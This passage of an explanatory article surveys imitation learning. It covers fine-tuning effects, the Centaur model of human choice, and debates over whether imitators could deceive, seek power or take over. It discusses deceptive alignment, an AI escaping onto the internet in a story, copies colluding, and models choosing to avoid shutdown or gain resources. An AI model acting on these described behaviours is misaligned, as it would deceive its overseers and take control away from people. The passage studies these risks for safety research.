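The imitators had learned how ChatGPT's answers look. On questions that ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also gave a list 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitator 81%, almost as often as ChatGPT did on a second try. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked a technical question about reinforcement learning, an imitator produced the same kind of overview, list and summary as ChatGPT, but the content was wrong throughout. Raters who didn't know the subject could easily miss this, and the team had left out programming questions because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably.

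The fall from 17% to 10% probably overstates how much the smaller model forgot. Answers counted as correct only if they matched the reference exactly, and a model trained on conversations may give the right name within a longer sentence. Gudibande and colleagues partly attribute the fall to a mismatch between the conversational training data and the tests. But the broad training did not improve programming or general knowledge either, while starting from larger models steadily improved results.

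The targeted training used only about 6,000 questions and answers, which can't have covered most of the facts in the test. The models more likely learned to produce facts they had already picked up in pretraining. Gudibande and colleagues think fine-tuning generally works this way.

Imitation can teach a model skills as well as style if the demonstrations cover those skills. The game-playing model Game2Player-9B learned how long to hold down a key because its training data showed this repeatedly. By contrast, public conversations with ChatGPT had little to do with most of the tests Gudibande and colleagues used.

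### Facts the model doesn't know

Suppose a labeller correctly answers "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County", a fact the model has never learned. A labeller with no more information than the model would have written "I don't know". Training on the correct answer makes "Hubbard County" more probable after this question, but it also encourages the model to name a specific place whenever somebody asks for one, whether or not it has learned the answer.

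This *knowledge mismatch* resembles the problem of the demonstrator who knows which door hides the cup. Labellers can't easily avoid it, because they don't know which facts the model has already learned. Conversely, if a labeller admits to not knowing one of those facts, the model learns to withhold a correct answer.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the idea on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They had the model answer each quiz question 170 times in total, using ten different sets of examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each copy on other questions.

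The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned few of the unknown facts and they had done little harm. With further training, it learned the rest and became less accurate. The accuracy of a copy trained only on unknown facts fell from a peak of 37.5% to 25.8% after 50 passes. On questions the original model had reliably answered correctly, the copy's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

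A simple formula described most of the variation between training runs:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* is the share of the dataset made up of known facts the model has learned, and *u* is the share made up of unknown facts it has learned. Learning an unknown fact therefore hurt the model slightly more than learning a known fact helped it. The harm extended to types of question that were absent from the fine-tuning data, which suggests that the model had learned to guess.

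*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises work by Kang and colleagues that provides further evidence for such a habit. When a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, its response resembles the responses to unfamiliar questions in its training data. Developers could therefore change the habit by changing the responses in those training examples.

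Gekhman and colleagues tried this by replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". Out of every 100 test questions, a model trained on the original answers got 43 right and 57 wrong. A model trained with the replacements got about 36 right and 22 wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Training it for longer also no longer reduced its accuracy on the questions it answered.

The experiment used one model and short quiz answers, and stopping training early avoided most of the harm. But developers sometimes want to train for longer, as they did with InstructGPT's 16 passes. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the makers of Meta's Llama 3 addressed the problem by matching their fine-tuning examples to what the model already knew.

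The results are also evidence against the theory that fine-tuning teaches only style. Training on facts that the model sometimes got right led to 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right. Both sets of examples had the same format, so the choice of examples affected how well the model could use its knowledge.

### Predicting ordinary people

Chatbot makers want their models to copy people's best answers, but psychologists who want to predict behaviour need a model that copies people's mistakes as well. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such model, Centaur, made by fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

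The Psych-101 dataset contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments, all written out as text. In one experiment, people learn by trial and error which trees grow best in two gardens. The transcript contains the instructions, a description of each tree, the key the person pressed and the points they earned. The training loss covers only the key presses. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor and adjusted only added parameters, equal in number to 0.15% of the model's original parameters.

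Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data it hadn't trained on, then on experiments that differed more and more from the training data. The table gives the average loss per choice, so lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
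| Choosing between three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

A loss of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. The new story and the third option are fairly small changes, especially as the training data included similar tasks with more than three options. Logical reasoning is a stricter test, because the team excluded all such tasks from the training data. Some of the improvement on logical reasoning may come from learning how inconsistent people are in general, which would help in almost any experiment.

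### Does Centaur read the instructions?

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was relying on patterns in the answers. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and changed the text in three ways:

- **No instructions.** Centaur received only the record of what happened in each trial. It still outperformed the specialised models on all four tasks.
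- **Choices only.** Centaur received nothing except the keys the person had pressed so far. It still outperformed the specialised models on two of the four tasks.
- **Misleading instructions.** New instructions told Centaur always to answer J. It mostly carried on predicting what people had really done, and again outperformed the specialised models on all four tasks.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, also found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from the sequence of earlier choices. When they removed this history, Centaur did worse than the specialised models on some tasks. The shortcut resembles the brake-light rule. If somebody presses the same key as last time in 80% of trials, a model can be right 80% of the time by always predicting a repeat, without using any information about the experiment.

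The test with misleading instructions is weaker evidence against Centaur than it seems. The people whose choices Centaur had to predict had never seen the order to press J, and after a few trials the transcript showed them pressing other keys, so a good predictor would have had reason to disregard the order. The test with choices alone is more convincing, though it counts as much against the specialised models as against Centaur. Liu and Ding also report that Centaur did best with the original text on every task, so it makes some use of the context.

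Binz and colleagues had Centaur complete three tasks from start to finish, so it couldn't rely on a person's earlier choices. In one task, which involves choosing between two uncertain options, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8, with a similar amount of deliberate exploration. But all three tasks came from experiments like those in its training data, and *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) cites later work in which Centaur's choices depended on earlier ones differently from people's. The paper still found Centaur's simulations useful for developing a theory of how people choose between products, in a task where each choice is independent of the last.

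Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind, even if its predictions are good. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model lacks basic human limits and behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions, and that predicting a choice doesn't explain it. These objections matter more to psychologists than to someone who only needs an accurate imitator.

### After Centaur

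Centaur's makers do not appear to have answered Liu and Ding directly. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that they had not responded to its questions before publication. The closest thing to a reply is a result in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, by Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026). Their new dataset, Psych-201, covers 208,021 people, and Centaur's predictions improved on the original model's by an average of 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it hadn't trained on. This supports the claim that Centaur generalises, but the team didn't alter the instructions, so it doesn't settle the main criticism.

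The study's main finding is that turning a pretrained model into a chat assistant made it slightly worse at predicting people. The effect grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Alibaba's Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. One likely reason is that developers train assistants to give correct answers, while people in experiments often give wrong ones. An ideal answer that a labeller spends hours on is also a poor guide to what the same person would do in a quick experiment.

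Telling a model a participant's age, nationality and other personal details barely changed how well it predicted that person. Records of the same person's behaviour in several tasks may be more useful. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) describes a model trained on such records from 591 people. The model predicted individuals better than Centaur in all 13 reported comparisons.

In October 2026, Binz and Schulz, two of Centaur's makers, published a far smaller model called CORE in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*. They built it from established ideas about memory, such as gradual forgetting and storing only what was unexpected. CORE learned from seven million choices in Psych-201 and had no pretraining on other text. It predicted people better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, though it had the advantage of training on the newer dataset.

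Binz and Schulz also ran CORE through the experiments without any human choices to continue from. It reproduced 50 of 67 effects that the original studies found in people, including all 11 on exploration. This test is broader than Centaur's three simulations and harder to pass by continuing a person's habits. CORE did worst on language and social judgement, where it reproduced 7 of 12 effects. Binz and Schulz think this is because people bring outside knowledge to such tasks, while CORE was trained only on transcripts of experiments.

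## Whether imitating people is a safe way to build AI

Most people who build imitators use copying to get a job done. Some AI safety researchers are interested in it because a machine that only does what people do should be no more dangerous than people are. They worry that future systems far more capable than a robot looking for a chair might take control away from people or even cause human extinction.

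### The copycat

In the Arbital essay with the block-stacking robot, Christiano describes a "copycat", an AI that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't scheme to take over the world, for example, unless its user would do so in its place. This protection is easy to understand, and nobody has to write a reward function that covers everything people care about.

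Christiano thinks two practical objections are manageable. A user can't be in the AI's situation, but can operate the AI by remote control, as people do with robots. If the user isn't skilled enough, a simpler AI can handle the basic movements while the user demonstrates, and the next AI can imitate the user and the simpler AI together.

The protection doesn't hold when the copy is imperfect, as with the robot whose closest match to the person was to fail every time. An imperfect copycat's behavior depends on how it approximates the person, so it isn't guaranteed to avoid things the person wouldn't do. Christiano adds that users wouldn't want that guarantee, because it would also keep the robot from stacking the blocks slowly but successfully.

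### Takeover as a bad imitation

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) gives the fullest defence of imitation. It argues that an advanced imitator of humans would very likely not seize total control and then cause or allow human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person, but training pushes it to be indistinguishable from one. Anyone who predicts a takeover therefore has to explain, step by step, how training could go so wrong.

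The argument that imitators of people wouldn't wipe out humanity is stronger than the argument that they wouldn't take control of it. Perhaps nobody has controlled all of humanity only because nobody has been able to. Plenty of people have sought as much power as they could get, and a faithful copy of one of them, with greater abilities, might get more. Reluctance to wipe out humanity comes from what people want, so an imitator should be more likely to keep it as its abilities grow. But an imitator with that reluctance could still seize power and keep everyone alive.

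### Learning to plan

David Krueger's 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that because people's decisions come partly from planning, a flexible model that favours simple explanations should learn something close to that planning when it learns to reproduce the decisions. But it probably won't learn the process exactly. If a person plans only a limited way ahead, or wants only a limited amount of something, the model might learn a version of the process without the limit. It could then pursue goals of its own, and seek the power and resources that help with almost any goal.

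Krueger was unsure how much this matters. The errors may be harmless, and engineers may be able to choose models that can't easily learn to plan. The model may also arrive at a very different solution because it lacks information that the person had.

Cohen and Hutter take the argument to be that "achieve this goal perfectly" is simpler to describe than "achieve this goal as a person would". They reply that an AI clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to notice the difference. People may spend hours on the wording of a paper, but they don't first take control of the world to make sure the paper gets finished. The recordings contain plenty of similar evidence that people don't act as perfect planners, and if a small change to the model would fit the recordings better, training should find it.

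This works against any planner that would have acted differently in the recorded situations. It is less effective against Krueger's example, because two planners can act identically in every recorded situation and differ only when a new option appears. Someone who plans ten years ahead and someone who plans a thousand may both walk straight to the chair. The recordings then give no reason to prefer either, and nobody has shown which one a large network would learn. Krueger has identified a real gap in what the recordings can determine, but has not shown that a network trained on them would learn a dangerous planner.

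### A planner inside the predictor

Three other arguments that Cohen and Hutter discuss also involve a planner that forms inside the imitator as it learns to predict people.

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think. The worry for imitation is that a good predictor may contain a part that directs its attention with the goal of predicting accurately, and controlling the world's computers would help it do that. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part only needs to model how its choices affect the current calculation, which ends when the prediction comes out. A model in which those choices also affect the outside world would be more complicated and no more accurate, since training has never included such effects. This argument is convincing for an imitator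 trained on fixed recordings, but weaker for methods such as DAgger, in which the imitator acts during training and its actions determine what it sees next.

In 2023, Yudkowsky argued on Twitter that a system able to simulate a person working out how to reach a goal must itself be able to work that out. Cohen and Hutter accept this but point out that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. A routine that simulates a manager planning to make computers may produce the text of the manager's emails, but no computers get made unless something sends those emails. Yudkowsky's argument gives no reason to expect any part of the imitator to carry out a plan that the manager wouldn't. But if developers later train the imitator with rewards, that training could use its ability to plan.

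Evan Hubinger and colleagues described *deceptive alignment* in 2019. A network might contain a planner with its own goal that imitates people well during training, so that training leaves it alone, and then acts differently once people rely on it. Its record in training would look as good as an honest imitator's. Cohen and Hutter note that the original examples concerned reinforcement learning, and that Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that this could happen. They make two objections to extending it to imitation:

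- **The planner would need unusual beliefs.** It would have to model itself as something on Earth that persists from one training update to the next. Predicting people's actions gives it little reason to do so.
- **Training would wear the planner away.** Some other part of the network has to work out what a person would do, and during training the planner's only job is to approve the result. "A rock could do that", so training should replace the planner with automatic approval and put its parameters to better use.

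Language models weaken the first objection, because their pretraining text includes descriptions of how developers train AI. A model may need to learn those facts to predict the text, although it could learn them without applying them to itself. The second objection depends on how the network is built, and Cohen and Hutter call it "not a knockdown argument". They have shown that nobody has made a good case that an imitator is likely to be deceptive, but they have not shown that deception is unlikely.

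### Stories about AI

Gwern Branwen's 2022 short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* is about an AI called HQU. While learning to predict web text, HQU comes across a page about an evil AI named Clippy, whose circumstances match its own. It puts the chance that it is Clippy at 0.001% and begins to favour what Clippy would do. It then treats this behaviour as further evidence that it is Clippy and raises the probability to 0.1%. Eventually it escapes onto the internet.

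Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator's data come from real people on Earth, so it has no reason to prefer the theory that it is a character in a story, unless someone deliberately sets up such a story. Even then, it would be imitating a human author. An author can describe a takeover in outline but doesn't know how to carry one out, so the imitator would produce a story rather than a working plan.

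HQU is also not a pure imitator, because it trains on rewards and acts on a tiny chance that it is Clippy when the reward would be enormous. But its growing conviction that it is Clippy is the self-delusion Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model wrongly treats its own choices as evidence. This can happen to a pure imitator too, so Cohen and Hutter dismiss the first step too quickly. Their point about the author is stronger, as long as the model stays within what an author would know.

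In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing about AI in the training data affects how a model behaves. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in an invented situation. One action was *misaligned*, meaning it served ends such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources against people's wishes.

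| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, topics the added documents covered | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| With most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With added documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| With added documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The added documents were only about 1% of the text. The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and their effect carried over to topics they didn't cover. After all the models had gone through the same further training and were instructed to be helpful and harmless, the model with good examples still chose the misaligned action less often, 9% of the time compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model with added bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one.

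The experiment tested choices between two written answers, not actions in the world, so the percentages shouldn't be taken as rates of real misbehaviour. But it does show a limit of the argument that a takeover would be a poor imitation of any human. A model told that it is an AI assistant predicts what an AI would do, not what a human would do, and it bases much of that prediction on what people have written about AI, including science fiction.

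### Simulated civilisations

One of the six arguments, which Christiano made in 2016, concerns an ideal predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced its data and gives shorter programs more weight. This weighting is called the *universal prior*. Some short programs might simulate a universe in which a civilisation evolves and guesses that such predictors exist elsewhere. The civilisation could deliberately output the same data the predictor has seen, so that the predictor relies on it, and then output a harmful prediction at a crucial moment.

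Cohen and Hutter reply that the civilisation would have to pick our world from all those worth influencing. A program that made the same choice without first simulating a civilisation would be simpler and so carry more weight. Christiano and Cohen had already argued about this at length in *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. Christiano thinks an advanced civilisation could produce signals that are much easier for a program to pick out than the data from one camera on Earth. Cohen answers that the civilisation can't know which of its signals the program outputs, so its intelligence doesn't help. They didn't agree in the end.

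Cole Wyeth had been sceptical of Christiano's argument but decided in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* that it isn't obviously flawed. The argument requires the other universe to be simple and to evolve intelligent life fairly quickly. Its inhabitants must also have huge amounts of computing power and a strong wish to influence universes they will never see. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not dangerous "in practice". No computer can run the ideal predictor, so the argument gives little reason to worry about a neural network trained on crowd data.

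### One action in a million

Cohen and Hutter's case rests on an advanced imitator copying people well, but an imitator with a good average score can still cause a rare disaster. Suppose an imitator matches its demonstrator perfectly, except that each action has a one-in-a-million chance of being something the demonstrator would never do. This adds about 0.000001 to its average loss, which no engineer would notice. Over a million actions, the imitator has a 63% chance of making such a mistake at least once. That hardly matters if the mistake is dropping a cup, but it can be disastrous if the mistake can't be undone.

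In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed an imitator that addresses this by asking the demonstrator for help when it is uncertain. They proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in control the whole time, there is a limit on how likely it can be with the imitator in control. Its requests for help also quickly become rarer. This is much closer to what Christiano's copycat was supposed to offer. But the demonstrator has to stay available, which is awkward for a crowdsourced project, just as it is with DAgger, and the method needs far too much computation to use without approximations.

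### Situations nobody has faced

In *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, Wyeth argues that any AI that reliably does what a person wants needs a detailed model of that person's values and also has to care about those values. Wyeth considers the caring hard to get right, but argues that a faithful model of the person makes it unnecessary, because running the model pursues the person's values as the person would. This works only if the model keeps acting like the person in new circumstances and over long periods.

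Ordinary behaviour cloning currently meets neither condition. The failures of the house-search and box-folding robots fit Christiano's early expectation that imitators would stop working before they became dangerous. This is only mildly reassuring, because these robots had little power to do harm. Krueger worries that an imitator could stay competent in a new situation while its aims drift away from the person's. Wyeth believes that, with care, an imitator's abilities won't extend further than its good behaviour, since both come from the same person. No experiment has tested this on an imitator capable of serious harm.

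Even a perfect copy leaves some uncertainty, because people don't know what they themselves would do with powers that nobody has ever had.

### Many fast copies

A computer can run many copies of a person at once, each faster than the original. A thousand copies working 100 times as fast as a person would do as much in a year as one person would in 100,000 years. Wyeth sees this as an advantage, because a trusted copy of a safety researcher could keep pace with other AI systems.

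An organisation with 100,000 staff does that much work too, and no organisation has taken control of humanity. But its staff have different aims, and some will refuse an order or report it, whereas copies of one person would be much more alike. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that several instances of the same AI may naturally collude because they are likely to share the same goals. The warning is about superintelligent agents in general, but the same reason applies to copies of a person.

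Imitating a crowd brings back some variety. An ideal imitator reproduces the crowd's proportions, so if 1% of the demonstrators would abuse a position of trust, about ten of 1,000 independent copies would too. Having every copy take the crowd's most common action would remove that minority, but it would also make the copies identical again, so they would all make the majority's mistakes at once. Cohen and Hutter compare an imitator with a single human, so their argument doesn't settle whether a large group of copies is as safe.

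### Bad habits that spread

People lie, cheat and lose their tempers, and behaviour cloning copies whatever is in the recordings. Fine-tuning a language model on bad behaviour in one narrow area, such as dishonest answers about one subject, can also make it behave badly in many others, an effect called *emergent misalignment*.

The spread is fairly regular. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often fine-tuned models showed a trained behaviour inside and outside the training area. After a standard mathematical transformation, the two rates lay close to a straight line, and models of different sizes from the Qwen and Llama families shared roughly the same line. Training more gently or for less time mostly reduced both rates together. Fine-tuning only the later layers worked better, because the model still learned the unsafe behaviour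 in the training area but showed less of it elsewhere.

How far a habit spreads also depends on the character the model plays during training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers trained a model playing a character called Competitor to exploit flaws in how tasks were scored. A measure of how far the habit stayed confined to that character was 34.6 points, but only 2.0 when they had first trained Competitor to respond like the model's default character. A crowd's bad answers may therefore do more damage when the model gives them as its default character than when it is clearly playing another one.

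The confined habit is also relevant to the dispute with Krueger. Cohen and Hutter consider it implausible that a model would act like a person in most situations and switch to perfect planning in a few. Networks can evidently learn to behave differently in different contexts, but here the researchers trained the difference in. Recordings of ordinary people would not train a model towards perfect planning in the same way.

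### Imitators that also learn from rewards

Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitators. They regard agents that plan far ahead to maximise a reward as a serious threat and want regulators to treat the two differently. Today's leading language models combine both kinds of training, because developers add reinforcement learning after the imitation stages. The case for safety therefore applies to the model before that step, and much less to the product people use.

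Developers often try to keep the benefits of imitation by penalising the model for moving away from the imitator, as Ouyang and colleagues did with InstructGPT. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) proved that this penalty doesn't reliably control an advanced agent. The penalty measures the model's distance from a prediction of the person's behaviour, not from the behaviour itself. In a familiar situation, the imitator might give a terrible action a probability of one in a billion, and a model that always takes it would lose about 20.7*β* points, where *β* is the strength of the penalty. In a situation unlike any in its data, the imitator is unsure what the person would do and might give the same action a probability of one in 1,000. The model would then lose only 6.9*β* points, which a large enough reward will outweigh.

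Cohen and colleagues say current systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, but they trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found signs that the problem could matter in practice. They suggest replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent would have to avoid any action the person might not take, and it would often have to ask in unfamiliar situations.

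Christiano doubts that developers will settle for imitation alone, because it sacrifices too much performance, as it did on the browser tasks that Humphreys and colleagues studied. In a discussion collected in *All of michaelcohen's Comments + Replies*, Christiano prefers reinforcement learning in which an overseer scores each proposed action without waiting to see its consequences. Christiano thinks this would be about as safe as imitation and more competitive. Cohen partly agrees, but would say that if the overseer first discusses the proposal with a large group of people, the action has already had consequences, and the agent could learn to influence the discussion.
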